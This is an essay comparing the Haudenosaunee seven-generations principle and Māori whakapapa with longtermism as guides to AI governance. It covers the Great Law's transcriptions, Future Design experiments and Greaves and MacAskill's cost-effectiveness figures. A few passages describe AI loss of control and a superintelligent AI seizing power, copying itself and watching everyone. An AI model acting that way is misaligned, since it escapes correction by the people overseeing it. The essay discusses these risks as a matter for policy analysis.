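# Indigenous intergenerational responsibility and longtermism as guides to AI governance

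## What is being compared, and why does it matter for AI?

Many Indigenous peoples hold that the living must answer to their ancestors, to their descendants, and to the land and other beings around them. Longtermism is a position in philosophy that makes the long-run future a central moral concern. A small group of researchers, mostly at the University of Oxford, developed it over the past two decades. Under both views, people alive now should act with later generations in mind. But the reasoning differs, and it isn't obvious that both would lead to the same advice for a government or a company about artificial intelligence.

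### Longtermism, existential risk and AI governance

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. "Long-run" here means thousands or millions of years, rather than the decades covered by a pension fund or a climate plan. Someone can accept this view and still think that reducing poverty today is an equally important priority. Strong longtermism holds that in the most important decisions today, effects on the far future matter most. Critics often name the weaker version but argue against the strong one. The best-known advocate of longtermism is the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, who set out the view for a general audience in *What We Owe the Future* (2022).

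An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Because the loss must be permanent, a disaster could kill a great many people and still fall outside the definition if humanity later recovered, while a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might fall inside it. The definition is close to one by Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes Ord's definition, along with the qualification that he does not mean the focus on humanity to exclude the value of the environment or of other animals. Many longtermists name AI as the leading source of existential risk this century, according to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). They usually fear loss of control, where AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or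 stop them.

AI governance means steering how people build and use AI, through laws, institutions, standards and companies' own rules. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, lists proposals that range from applying existing law, through new laws and institutions, to temporary or permanent pauses. The vocabulary is unsettled. A companion review, *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, counts 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI systems alone, and gives an example of how a badly chosen term can weaken a policy. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", which it defined at first as machines capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon passed that threshold. Officials had to revise it six times within a decade, and the controls still grew steadily less effective.

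Rules cover only what their drafters thought to include, and people who work on AI governance don't all focus on the same things. *Governing AI for the public good* (2026), from the Oxford Martin School, describes the aim as securing public benefit from advanced AI and managing systemic risk. United Nations University's *AI Governance Shaped by Indigenous Peoples* (2026) summarises an opinion piece in which Gio Lugo Miole and Jonghwi Park argue that Indigenous peoples should have real authority over how developers use their data, languages, knowledge and cultural materials. These aims are compatible, but someone could work on either for years without encountering the other.

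### Who counts as Indigenous

No United Nations body has adopted an official definition of "Indigenous". The UN fact sheet *Who are indigenous peoples?* recommends identifying Indigenous peoples rather than defining them. The fundamental criterion is self-identification, which means that a person identifies as Indigenous and the community accepts that person as a member. Other characteristics include continuity with societies that existed before colonisers or settlers arrived, a strong link to a territory, a distinct language and social system, a non-dominant position in the wider society, and a resolve to remain a distinct people.

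A single criterion for who counts as Indigenous tends to give wrong results. The ICCA Consortium's *Indigenous peoples* uses the Philippines to show how a test based only on links to pre-colonial society could include far too many people. The same page explains that the plural "peoples" matters legally because international law recognises that peoples, as collectives, have a right to self-determination. They are therefore more than groups whose interests others should consider, which will matter for the question of who may decide about AI.

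*Indigenous Peoples*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), reports that there are more than 476 million Indigenous people in over 90 countries. Their languages and histories vary so much that "Indigenous thought" has to mean many traditions, not one. Writing that "Indigenous people think seven generations ahead" attributes to all of them, including reindeer herders in Norway, a teaching associated above all with one confederacy in north-eastern North America.

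Some similarities are real, and the people who hold the ideas are best placed to point them out. In *We are all ancestors-in-training*, the Māori lawyer Kingi Snelgar (2026) credits the Haudenosaunee with the seven-generations principle, which teaches that decisions should be weighed by their effect on descendants seven generations on. Snelgar says the Māori world has the same idea "in a different language". The Māori version is based on whakapapa, the ordering of the world by genealogical layers that link people, ancestors, descendants, land and other beings. Snelgar describes each person as a link in that chain, answerable to the seven generations behind them as well as the seven ahead. So although Snelgar equates the two ideas, the Māori one includes a duty to the past that a rule concerned only with future effects would leave out.

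A handful of traditions recur in the literature on AI and future generations:

- The Haudenosaunee, whom outsiders have long called the Iroquois, are a confederacy of six nations. The Onondaga and the Seneca are two of them.
- The Anishinaabe are a group of related peoples around the Great Lakes, and the Potawatomi belong to it. The Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte writes about kinship, by which Whyte means bonds of mutual responsibility that need not rest on descent and whose quality depends on consent, trust and reciprocity.
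- Among Māori thinkers, Krushil Watene (2022) is a moral and political philosopher who belongs to the communities of Ngāti Manu, Te Hikutu and Ngāti Whātua Ōrākei, and to Tonga. In *Indigenous philosophy and intergenerational justice*, Watene explains that Māori philosophy understands well-being and justice primarily through relationships and the reciprocal responsibilities that come with them. Christine Winter, whom the Blog of the APA's *How Intergenerational Is the Academy?* (2022) interviewed, builds a political theory of justice between generations from a Māori perspective.
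- The Lakota of the northern Plains, the Cree of Canada and the Hawaiians come in mainly through artists and scholars who have written about AI directly, among them Suzanne Kite (Lakota), Archer Pechawis (Cree) and Noelani Arista (Hawaiian).

The list covers only a small part of the world's Indigenous population. By the FAO's count, more than 70 per cent of that population lives in Asia and the Pacific, the large majority of it in Asia, yet none of the peoples listed is from Asia. Conclusions drawn from these traditions are therefore limited to them.

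### How writers have set the two side by side

Few scholars have directly compared longtermism with any Indigenous tradition. Writers have mostly treated the seven-generations principle as a precursor to longtermism or as a criticism of it.

MacAskill does the former. In the opening chapter of *What We Owe the Future*, he argues that concern for future generations is common sense across many intellectual traditions, and he offers the Haudenosaunee as an especially clear case. He quotes the Gayanashagowa, or Great Law of Peace, the confederacy's oral constitution, which tells its leaders to "have always in view not only the present but also the coming generations". He also quotes Oren Lyons, a faithkeeper he identifies with the Onondaga and Seneca nations, who asks whether each decision will benefit the seventh generation. The number seven comes from Lyons, not from the line of the constitution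 that MacAskill quotes.

MacAskill argues that future people count, that there could be a great many of them, and that we can make their lives go better. The chapter's Haudenosaunee example supports the first claim but has no bearing on the second, and the sheer number of future people is what makes longtermism distinctive. A few paragraphs later, MacAskill compares future people to the inhabitants of an undersea Atlantis whom our waste might poison. We have no special relationship with them and owe them no repayment, but he thinks their interests should still count. The image suits his purpose but is an odd one to set beside Lyons, because the seventh generation are descendants, and MacAskill never asks whether a duty to descendants has the same basis as a duty to strangers.

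Sympathetic readers have made the link tighter than he did. Time's review of the book calls the "seventh-generation" approach a great example of responsibility to those who come after, and places such thinking at the book's core. A year earlier, Samuel's *What we owe to future generations* (2021), an article for the news site Vox, had brought the two together for a wide audience. Pablo's *How to be a good ancestor* (2021) shared excerpts on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for the movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited time and money. Much of longtermism grew out of that movement. One commenter, evelynciara, was glad to see longtermism tied to philosophies from outside it. The passage the commenter liked credits "several Indigenous communities" with seventh-generation decision making but names none of them. It reports one concrete case of influence,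 in which the Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo learned of the principle on a visit to the United States and was inspired to found the Future Design movement. One forum comment is thin evidence of what longtermists in general think, but it shows a friendly attitude, with little curiosity about whether the Indigenous principle might conflict with longtermism.

In *Seventh Generation vs. (sigh) 'Longtermism'*, Christopher MacDonald (2023) begins with a custom he attributes to the Haudenosaunee, in which someone at important deliberations speaks for descendants seven generations on. He takes seven generations to be the span that physical touch can connect, since a child in the middle of the chain could hold a great-great-grandparent's hand and, in old age, a great-great-grandchild's. (That chain has nine generations. Seven would run from great-grandparent to great-grandchild.) He believes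 the custom was meant less to secure sustainable outcomes than to make kinship across time part of the deliberations, so that people on a particular piece of land could agree on what was right in the present.

He sees longtermism as the reverse. He describes it as a calculation in which some 10^58 hypothetical people, many of them in space, outweigh everyone now alive, and he objects that the elite who would rearrange the world for those people are not the ones who would bear the burden. This objection about who decides and who bears the burden is the best point in the essay, and it doesn't depend on any reading of the Haudenosaunee. Other charges are weaker. He says that longtermists begin by measuring value in money, but in his chapter MacAskill counts lives and how well they go. He also complains that climate change is missing from their list of existential risks, but he was relying on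 a newspaper article by MacAskill. In the book's first chapter, MacAskill calls decarbonisation a proof of concept for longtermism and a baseline for judging other projects.

MacDonald is a translator and interpreter in South Wales, and he claims no Indigenous affiliation in the essay. He cites no Haudenosaunee source for the custom, which he introduces with "it is said", and he presents his account of its purpose as something he likes to believe. The essay is therefore evidence of how an outsider has used the seventh generation against longtermism, not of what Haudenosaunee people think of longtermism or AI. He asks one pointed question about AI, which is why the movement's rich sponsors pour money into a technology they call dangerous, and his imaginary longtermist vanishes before answering. His imaginary descendants, asked about the environmental crisis, tell him that it is about equity,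 not technology. He does not argue that the danger from AI is small.

*Longtermism*, Lucía Muñoz-Sueiro's glossary entry for the environmental humanities, separates longtermism from long-term thinking. Advertisers, policymakers and climate activists all appeal to the long term, but Muñoz-Sueiro reserves "longtermism" for a specific ideology with its own promoters, funders and agenda. Muñoz-Sueiro encountered it during doctoral fieldwork at a gathering of basket weavers in Castilla-La Mancha, Spain, where a speaker from the Long Now Foundation told the weavers how to be good ancestors and put a zero in front of every date. The American foundation is behind a clock built to run for 10,000 years inside a Texas mountain. Drawing on the philosopher Michelle Bastian, Muñoz-Sueiro calls such projects "chronowashing" when they make institutions seem profound while concealing present inequality. Bastian's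 alternative is relational time, which focuses on the bonds and care within a period of time rather than its length. The entry's Indigenous example is tinawon rice, which the Ifugao of the Philippines grow to a rhythm not set by the clock or economic calculation.

Separating long-term thinking from longtermism is useful because it allows a person to care about the distant future and reject longtermism without contradiction. Rupert Read and Émile Torres's *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth* (2023) even argues that longtermism is at odds with long-term thinking. But the entry's account of the ideology is imprecise. The talk in Spain covered a library for future readers, a party planned for 2269 and the return of the woolly mammoth, none of which has much to do with existential risk. The entry also treats longtermism in general as giving future people priority over present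 ones, which is closer to the strong version. One criticism it includes is that longtermists arbitrarily put superintelligent AI ahead of more immediate dangers. Whether that choice is arbitrary depends on how likely and how bad the AI danger is. Ifugao rice growing shows that people can live by a different sense of time, but it doesn't help us estimate that danger.

### The question these comparisons leave open

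Can Indigenous frameworks weigh long-run AI risk rather than just dismiss it? Weighing a risk means judging what would be lost, how seriously to take the chance of losing it, and what people should give up now to reduce that chance, then letting those judgments affect a decision. It does not require agreeing with longtermists. Someone could weigh the danger and rank it below poverty or climate change because the arguments for it seem weak, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* points out that such doubts would strengthen the case for those causes. Someone could also accept the danger but refuse a particular remedy because it mistreats people who never agreed to it. Replying only that present injustice is the real issue, however, dismisses the risk without weighing it. MacAskill doesn't ask whether Indigenous frameworks can weigh AI risk, because he borrows from Indigenous thought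 only the premise he already shares, and MacDonald has settled the matter before AI comes up.

As of late 2026, AI already places demands on Indigenous peoples' land and knowledge, and its developers are working towards systems that longtermists fear nobody will control. In July, Gabay (2026) reported in *Data centers are booming. Indigenous leaders want help protecting their lands* that the largest data centres need vast amounts of land, energy and water. In November, Hill (2026) interviewed the Māori technologist Amber Craig for *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*. Craig likened today's AI and data systems to the Doctrine of Discovery, the old European legal claim to lands where other peoples already lived. She proposed that people treat data as a living treasure with its own whakapapa, to be looked after rather than owned.

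## Where does the seven-generations principle come from, and what does it require?

The popular form of the seven-generations principle is roughly "in every deliberation, we must consider the impact on the seventh generation". Writers usually credit it to the Great Law of Peace, the oral constitution that MacAskill quotes. *Imaginary future generations* (Timilsina, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2021) quotes it as a claim made in the Great Law itself. The written transcriptions of the law don't contain the sentence. But Haudenosaunee leaders do teach the principle and trace it to the founder of their confederacy, so its absence from the transcriptions is a smaller problem than it first appears.

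### The Great Law and its transcriptions

The Mohawk, Oneida, Onondaga, Cayuga and Seneca had killed one another in feuds that lasted generations before they founded the confederacy, as Williams relates in *Kayanerenkó:wa* (2019). The Haudenosaunee credit a messenger they call the Peacemaker with ending the wars and giving them the Great Law. The exact date is unknown. Lyons (2008) places it about a thousand years ago in *Looking Toward the Seventh Generation*, a lecture at the University of Arizona, while Murphy reports estimates between 1390 and 1500 in *About the Iroquois Constitution*. The Tuscarora joined in about 1715 and became the sixth nation.

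For most of that time the law existed in memory, public recitation and wampum, the strings and belts of shell beads that record agreements. The best-known English text is *The constitution of the Five nations* (1916), by Arthur Parker, the archaeologist of the New York State Museum, who was of Seneca descent. Parker acknowledges in his introduction that people had only recently begun to write the law down. His main sources were two manuscripts from the Six Nations reserve in Ontario, one assembled by Seth Newhouse and the other compiled by the chiefs of the Six Nations. An outsider's misunderstanding therefore can't easily explain why the seventh generation is missing from the text.

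Parker's text has 117 numbered laws, and the closest match to the popular sentence is in law 28, which covers the installation of a chief (a "Lord" in Parker's English). A speaker tells the new chief that his skin must be seven spans thick, so that anger and criticism don't get through it. The chief must forget self-interest and keep in view the coming generations, "even those whose faces are yet beneath the surface of the ground". In this law and in law 24, seven is the thickness of the skin in spans, not a number of generations. Law 57, which binds five arrows together as a symbol of union, has the nations legislate "for the interest of future generations" and gives no number. The transcription plainly includes a duty to people not yet born, with no stated limit.

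In his lecture, Lyons recites recognisably the same speech. The Peacemaker tells the leaders that they will need skin seven spans thick, like the bark of a tree, because their own families and friends will abuse them. He tells them not to think of themselves, their families or even their generation. He then says, "Make your decisions on behalf of the seventh generation coming", a line missing from Parker's version. Lyons next describes the faces that also appear in Parker, looking up from the earth, "layer upon layer waiting their time".

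One possible explanation is that the manuscripts shortened a fuller spoken instruction. Another is that speakers at some point moved the number seven from the skin to the generations. They could easily have done this by mistake or to improve the passage, since it already mentioned both. The resemblance between the two versions is consistent with either explanation.

### What weight a spoken law carries

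How much the gap matters depends on how complete a record the transcription is. Arthur writes in *Where License Reigns With All Impunity* that the Grand Council of the Haudenosaunee prefers no single version of the law, and that many traditional leaders feel no written version contains all the oral history. Arthur also quotes the scholar Snow's view that Newhouse's manuscript reveals at least as much about politics on the Grand River in the late nineteenth century as about the founding of the league. On this view, a transcription records what some people recited at one time and place, so a teaching's absence from it is weak evidence that nobody taught it.

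An article in the Two Row Times describes elders reciting the Great Peace day after day before a whole community, whose members would stand up and correct any change. The article argues that being written down does not make Canadian law superior to the Great Peace, because Canadian law changes every year while the Great Peace has stayed the same over millennia.

Correction by a knowledgeable audience guards against change but does not make it impossible. Lyons himself, quoted on PBS's *Ely Parker 1844-1865*, has the Peacemaker speak of "the seven generations coming" rather than the seventh. Under law 16, the council may also amend the law by voting to add a new beam to the structure, and such additions are called "Added to the Rafters". A teaching could therefore bind chiefs today even if the Peacemaker never spoke it, much as an amendment to the United States Constitution binds although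 it was not in the 1787 text. The comparison is imperfect because Congress and the states recorded their votes, and no comparable record exists for the seventh-generation teaching.

There is good evidence that the Haudenosaunee now teach the principle, though much of it comes from one speaker, Lyons, whom both MacAskill and PBS quote. Lyons sits in the council at Onondaga, the confederacy's central fire, and says he takes his instructions from the councils. In a talk at Pace University, quoted in *Scanno*, he calls serving the seventh generation the mandate of the council of chiefs. There is no evidence that a centuries-old text contains the popular sentence. Even the word "law" may mislead. Arthur quotes Kenneth Deer (Atsenhaienton), who objects to the name "Great Law" and prefers to think of guidelines that help people reach harmony.

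### How far is seven generations?

People usually count the seven generations forward. At 20 to 25 years each, they span about 140 to 175 years, so a council that met in 2026 would consider people living sometime between 2166 and 2201.

Popular accounts often put the living in the middle of the seven, with three generations behind them and three ahead. This shortens the forward view to 60 or 75 years and adds an obligation to the people who came before. MacDonald's chain of hands fits this reading. Lyons does not support the shorter count, because his seventh generation is always still to come. But he also told his audience that seven generations ago someone was looking out for him, or he would not be here, and that each person is somebody's seventh generation. This is close to Snelgar's Māori version, which counts seven generations in both directions and spans about twice as long.

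Lyons's switch between "the seventh generation" and "the seven generations" could also matter. He can hardly mean only the seventh, since he also speaks of layer upon layer of faces. Under a test based only on the seventh generation, a project could impoverish the first six for its sake and still pass. In the PBS wording, the coming generations should "enjoy what you have today". Read literally, this requires the living to leave their descendants no worse off, but not to make the future as good as possible.

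Every council is supposed to look seven generations ahead from its own time, so the duty does not end after the seventh generation. But a single council has no explicit reason to study a harm that would begin in the twentieth generation, unless it follows law 28, which refers to the unborn without specifying a number of generations.

The principle specifies whom leaders should keep in mind and whose interests they should set aside, but it has no method for comparing a certain loss now with an uncertain benefit in 150 years. In his lecture, Lyons also gives an instruction that puts all life, including trees, fish, animals and water, in the leaders' hands, and he explains this as a matter of relationship. The Great Law does address danger. In law 2 the founders set an eagle on top of the Tree of Peace to watch for distant evil and warn the people, and law 61 begins with the case of a great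 calamity that threatens "the generations rising and living".

### Consensus and the power to remove a chief

The custom that MacDonald describes is not in Parker's text, which provides no seat for the unborn and no official to speak for them. Every chief carries the duty, and other people can punish a chief who neglects it.

Murphy reproduces the council's procedure in full. The Mohawk and Seneca chiefs discuss a question first and must agree unanimously. They then pass it to the Cayuga and Oneida chiefs, who must also be unanimous. The Onondaga chiefs, known as the Firekeepers, confirm the decision if the two sides agree and settle it if they don't. If the Firekeepers reject a decision that both sides support, the sides reconsider it, and if they still support it, the Firekeepers must confirm it. One group of Mohawk chiefs only listens, to catch mistakes. The council can't pass anything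 if the Mohawk chiefs protest.

Requiring unanimity slows decisions and gives several groups the chance to stop a reckless plan. It protects descendants well against a harmful new project but badly against harm already under way, because any group that benefits from delay can hold up the remedy.

The women whom Lyons and others call clan mothers can order a chief's removal. In Parker's text, the chiefs' titles belong to particular families in the female line. The women of the family choose one of their sons for a vacant title, and their male relatives, the related clans and the other chiefs must agree. If a chief plainly does not have the people's welfare in mind, or breaks the Great Law, the men or women of the confederacy may warn him three times. After that, the war chief, a messenger and military officer, strips him of his title by order of the women and returns to them the deer antlers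 that mark his office. Law 59 covers wrongdoing by a group of chiefs, or even the whole council. The women warn them three times, then the women's general council takes up the case, and finally the men decide whether to depose them or club them to death.

A chief can be removed for disobeying the law, and the speech that installs a chief includes the coming generations. It is therefore easy to infer that neglecting the unborn is grounds for removal, though no clause says so explicitly. The chiefs and people must also renew their consent by meeting every five years to ask whether they are still of one mind. If any nation will not pledge itself again, the law dissolves.

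Lyons told his audience in 2008 that the Onondaga still raise and remove leaders in this way. Nobody seems to have measured whether the arrangement led to better decisions for descendants. As evidence, Lyons points to his people's survival through removals and genocide, which he credits to their sense of responsibility for all life. That sense of responsibility may well have helped, but survival has many causes.

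### Imaginary future generations

Saijo, whose Future Design movement was influenced by the principle, built an experimental programme around a spokesperson for future people. Accounts differ on how direct the influence was. Timilsina and colleagues, including Saijo, write that their main idea comes from the Great Law. But in the Intergenerational Foundation's *Designing the world with future generations in mind* (2022), Saijo says he proposed imaginary future generations "out of the blue" at a dinner in Massachusetts. The Future Design Research Center, which he leads, dates the dinner to March 2012 and says he was answering someone who had pointed out that his mechanism left out future people.

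Yoshio Kamijo, Saijo and others published the founding experiment in 2017. *Futurability, Survivability, and the Non-Steady State in the Intergenerational Sustainability Dilemma* (Saijo, 2024) explains the game. Three people form a "generation" and have ten minutes to choose between two sums of money, then divide the chosen sum among themselves. Option A pays X yen and option B pays X − 900. If the group chooses A, X falls by 900 yen for the next group. If it chooses B, X stays the same. Later groups can neither reward nor punish earlier ones. X starts at 3,600 yen, so five generations that always choose A receive 3,600, 2,700, 1,800, 900 and nothing, a total of 9,000 yen. Five that always choose B receive 2,700 each, a total of 13,500 yen.

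In some groups, the experimenters picked one member at random to negotiate on behalf of future groups, for no extra pay. Of the groups with such a negotiator, 60 per cent (21 of 35) chose the sustainable option B, compared with 28 per cent (7 of 25) of those without one. The other members shifted too, with just over half ending up in favour of B in a setting where most ordinary participants wanted A.

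That is a big difference from an easy change, but the experiment was small. Its participants were students at one Japanese university, and the experimenters worried that they might feel strong pressure to do what their professors seemed to want. The 60 decisions were also not independent, because they came from only 12 separate chains and each group could see on a whiteboard what earlier groups had chosen. Timilsina and colleagues analyzed recordings of the same discussions, so their paper adds detail but is not a replication. They found that it also helped when someone opened the conversation from a neutral standpoint. One obstacle they identified was the fear that later groups would waste the sacrifice, as Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax*.

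The effect has not appeared consistently in other places. In *Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and the degree of capitalism in societies* (2017), Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo ran the game in Bangladesh. Rural groups chose the sustainable option much more often than urban groups did, and the imaginary future person made no effective difference among urban people. Later summaries disagree about whether it made a difference in the villages. Kuo and colleagues write that it had a significant impact there, whereas Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021), in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, write that it did not work with the general public in Bangladesh at all.

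The researchers responded by changing the treatment. In "future ahead and back", which Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo (2023) describe in *Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and a potential resolution*, all group members first play the next generation and make requests of the present one. Then they return to their own position and decide. Shahen and colleagues tried a one-person version on 97 people, each of whom faced 36 situations. People chose the sustainable option 33.7 per cent of the time in the ordinary game and 44.5 per cent of the time after imagining themselves in the next generation. The difference was borderline when the researchers compared individuals (p = 0.072). It looks much stronger when all the choices are pooled, but pooling treats each person's 36 choices as if 36 people had made them. The treated group also happened to contain fewer cooperative people, and a regression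 that adjusted for this put the effect at about 16 percentage points.

Studies outside the original game suggest that imagining future generations affects what people choose in surveys and games much more than what they give up. Kuo and colleagues surveyed people in Taiwan and asked half of them to imagine future generations' lives and take their part. That half was 11 per cent more likely to choose a carbon tax over a scheme without one, although nobody had to pay it. The same paper mentions an earlier study in which the exercise did not make people more willing to donate to environmental organisations. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) studied 1,654 American parents, some of whom read an AI-generated letter from a future person, in one version their own child. The letters made them feel more for future generations but had no detectable effect on their support for climate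 policy or their donations.

In *Cultivating multigenerational moral expansion*, Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025) asked Americans to imagine leading a "Future Generations Committee" under an invented federal law and to write a speech. This raised their moral concern for future people by about a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small. When given 100 points of concern to share out, people in the control group gave about 66 to family, friends and acquaintances and at most 9 to future generations, while the committee heads gave about 61 and at most 11. More people seem to have dropped out of the committee exercise than the others, so those who finished it may have been keener to begin with.

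A spokesperson may not be necessary. Testori (2026), in *When money is not enough*, ran two experiments, each with more than a thousand participants, in which people drew on a shared resource. Knowing that their decisions would affect a future generation was enough to make sustainable outcomes more likely. Moderate payments alone did not have this effect, but combining payments with this knowledge worked best.

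Japanese governments have adopted the method anyway. According to Saijo, the town of Yahaba declared itself a Future Design town in 2018, set up a Future Strategy Department and used the method to draw up its comprehensive plan, and the Ministry of Finance formed a team in 2022. In these exercises, residents imagine living in a year such as 2050 at their current age, design life there and send advice back to the present. None of this research tests whether people can keep the seventh generation in mind, because 2050 is little more than one generation away and the next generation in the laboratory was other participants in a waiting room. The imaginary person also has far less power than a Haudenosaunee council has over its members, since nobody can dismiss a group that ignores the advice.

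### A commissioner in Wales and a declaration in New York

Other governments have tried permanent institutions. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act of 2015 requires Welsh public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. It also created a commissioner who reviews their work and makes recommendations, which they must answer, but who can't veto anything. Supporters most often cite a planned motorway around Newport, which the commissioner opposed and the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled in 2019. He cited cost and environmental damage, so it is hard to know how much the Act contributed. When campaigners tried to use the Act that same year to stop a school closure, a High Court judge refused them permission and treated the Act's duties as too general and aspirational for a court to enforce. The commissioner can do little beyond speaking publicly, but the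 office still gives future generations more representation than an imaginary person in a ten-minute discussion does.

The United Nations' Declaration on Future Generations, which member states adopted in September 2024 alongside the Pact for the Future, is weaker still. It commits governments in general terms to take account of people who do not yet exist, and it is not legally binding. It would be hard to name a decision it has changed. Member states plan to review progress at the General Assembly session that opens in 2028.

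### Who may use the principle?

Some critics object, with some justification, that outsiders romanticise the Haudenosaunee and adopt only the attractive part of their law. Murphy began his research because a book claimed that the Iroquois constitution opened with "We the people, to form a union". He never found the sentence, but he still concluded that the Iroquois had considerably influenced the American constitution, and he invites his readers to "be amazed". In his account for the Intergenerational Foundation, Saijo writes that the Iroquois "pretended to be seven generations ahead of themselves" when making important decisions. Parker's text describes no such role-play, which is Saijo's own contribution. Crediting the Haudenosaunee with it obscures their own idea, which was to let the women dismiss a chief who forgot the people's welfare.

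People who borrow the principle also tend to leave out its connection to land. In his 2008 lecture, Lyons moves from the seventh generation to the Doctrine of Discovery, which he traces from a papal decree of 1493 through a United States Supreme Court ruling of 1823 to a recent ruling against the Oneida. He mentions that he had just flown in from Sweden on a passport issued at Onondaga. For him, the teaching belongs to nations that still exist and still claim territory, including land where his American listeners live.

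Yet Lyons wants outsiders to use the principle. He says he became a runner, or messenger, because his people noticed that he could talk as outsiders do and told him, "You get out there and you tell them." He asks people of every race to work together because he thinks the survival of the species is at stake. In an interview with the journalist Tim Knauss, which the Onondaga Nation carries on its website, he urges business and political leaders to follow the teaching and tells them that "business as usual is over".

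One man can't give permission for six nations, even with instructions from their councils, and other Haudenosaunee may object to particular uses. But his position is hard to reconcile with the view that outsiders shouldn't use the principle. Snelgar offers one example of how to use it, crediting the Haudenosaunee and then arguing from whakapapa. A longtermist could similarly attribute Lyons's words to Lyons, drop the sentence that isn't in the Great Law, and say that the case for caring about people a million years from now has to rest on other arguments.

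## How does longtermism get from future people to AI risk?

Longtermists argue in five steps that we should care about people a million years from now and make AI one of our top priorities for their sake.

1. Future people matter as much as people alive today.
2. There could be vastly more of them than there are of us.
3. Some of the things people can do now would predictably improve their prospects.
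4. So in the most important decisions, effects on the far future outweigh effects on the near future.
5. Reducing the risks from advanced AI is among the best ways to affect the far future.

Many people accept only the first three steps. Step 4 is strong longtermism, and its most careful defence is Greaves and MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They suggest that the far future begins 100 years from now, so the Haudenosaunee seventh generation falls within it. Their claim covers only decisions about how a society or a person should spend money that could go to any cause, and about which career to choose. They argue that in those decisions, any option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future.

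### Do future people count equally?

The first step is to reject pure time preference, economists' term for giving someone's welfare less weight only because it comes later. At a rate of 1 per cent a year, one life now would count for about as much as 145 lives in 500 years, or 21,000 lives in 1,000 years. Greaves and MacAskill concede that even a modest rate would defeat their argument, but reply that almost all moral philosophers reject such a rate. Economists are less united. In a survey that Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38 per cent of specialists on the subject agreed that the rate should be zero.

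### How many people could there be?

Ord writes in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that our species is about 300,000 years old, that a typical species lasts around a million years, and that the Earth should stay habitable for roughly a billion more. In one cautious case, Greaves and MacAskill assume that humanity stays on Earth for another 10,000 centuries with ten billion lives in each, for a total of 10^14, or a hundred trillion. The total rises to 10^27 if humanity settles the solar system, and to 10^45 if conscious digital minds fill the Milky Way. That is their largest number, and it is still far below the 10^58 people MacDonald complains about.

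In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. It has about 10^13 stars, so if ten billion people could live around each, 10^23 people could be alive at once. He calculates that the same stars could support 10^38 lives a century if computers ran simulated minds instead.

These numbers describe possible futures and are not forecasts. The argument uses the expected number of future people, which is an average over all the possibilities, weighted by their probability. The largest possibilities dominate this average. For example, a 0.01 per cent chance that biological humans fill the galaxy adds 10^32 people to it, whereas a 50 per cent chance that nobody comes after us only halves it. Greaves and MacAskill use 10^24 as their main estimate, but they also run the argument with 10^18 and with the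 Earthbound 10^14 because they see why readers might distrust a case built on speculative scenarios.

### What a hundred dollars buys

The large number of future people doesn't mean that anyone today can help them. The effects of most decisions may fade until nobody could predict whether they would do good or harm a thousand years later. Greaves and MacAskill call this the washing-out hypothesis and accept that it is true of some decisions. The exceptions they identify depend on persistent states, which are conditions that last for an extremely long time once the world enters them.

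Extinction is the plainest example of a lasting state, since humanity is very unlikely to evolve twice. Rule by a superintelligent AI is another, because such a system could copy itself, watch everyone and never age. An AI might seize power for its own purposes, or an authoritarian leader might use AI to crush all opposition and then hand society over to a machine with the same ideology. If the world could soon enter a state like that, a small change now in the odds of it happening would make a difference for as long as the state lasted.

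Their sum for AI goes as follows, on the cautious count of future people:

- Over the coming century, the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction is 0.1 per cent.
- Spending $1 billion carefully would avert 1 per cent of those catastrophes. Since 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, the money cuts the risk by one in 100,000.
- $100 is a ten-millionth of $1 billion, so its share of the cut is one in a trillion.
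- With 10^14 lives at stake, a one-in-a-trillion cut is worth 100 lives.

They compare this with insecticide-treated bed nets, which save a life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. On these figures, AI work does 4,000 times as much good. The table gives their results for other causes, in lives saved per $100.

| $100 spent on | If 10^24 future lives | If 10^18 | If 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
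| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bed nets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

In the right-hand column, only AI does better than the nets. So anyone who would rather not count on space settlement or conscious machines has to rely on the AI row, which has the weakest evidence behind it. Astronomers have surveyed the sky for asteroids, but the 0.1 per cent and 1 per cent figures for AI are judgements, and the paper acknowledges that no hard numbers exist to guide them.

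Greaves and MacAskill stress that this calculation also depends on how neglected the problem is at the time. As of 2020, Open Philanthropy, by their account the only major foundation with a key focus on AI risk, was spending under $30 million a year on it. They aren't sure strong longtermism would still be true if the world already devoted a tenth of its income to the far future.

Longtermists are still debating how far the conclusion extends. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) includes both supporters and critics, and one of its editors, the philosopher David Thorstad, is among the view's most persistent critics. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney argue that the standard arguments support only a minimal form of the view, and they reach no firm conclusion about whether a more expansive form is right. The difference matters for AI governance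 because showing that the next billion dollars should go to AI safety doesn't show that a minister should judge a planning application by its effects in the year one million.

### Safety before speed

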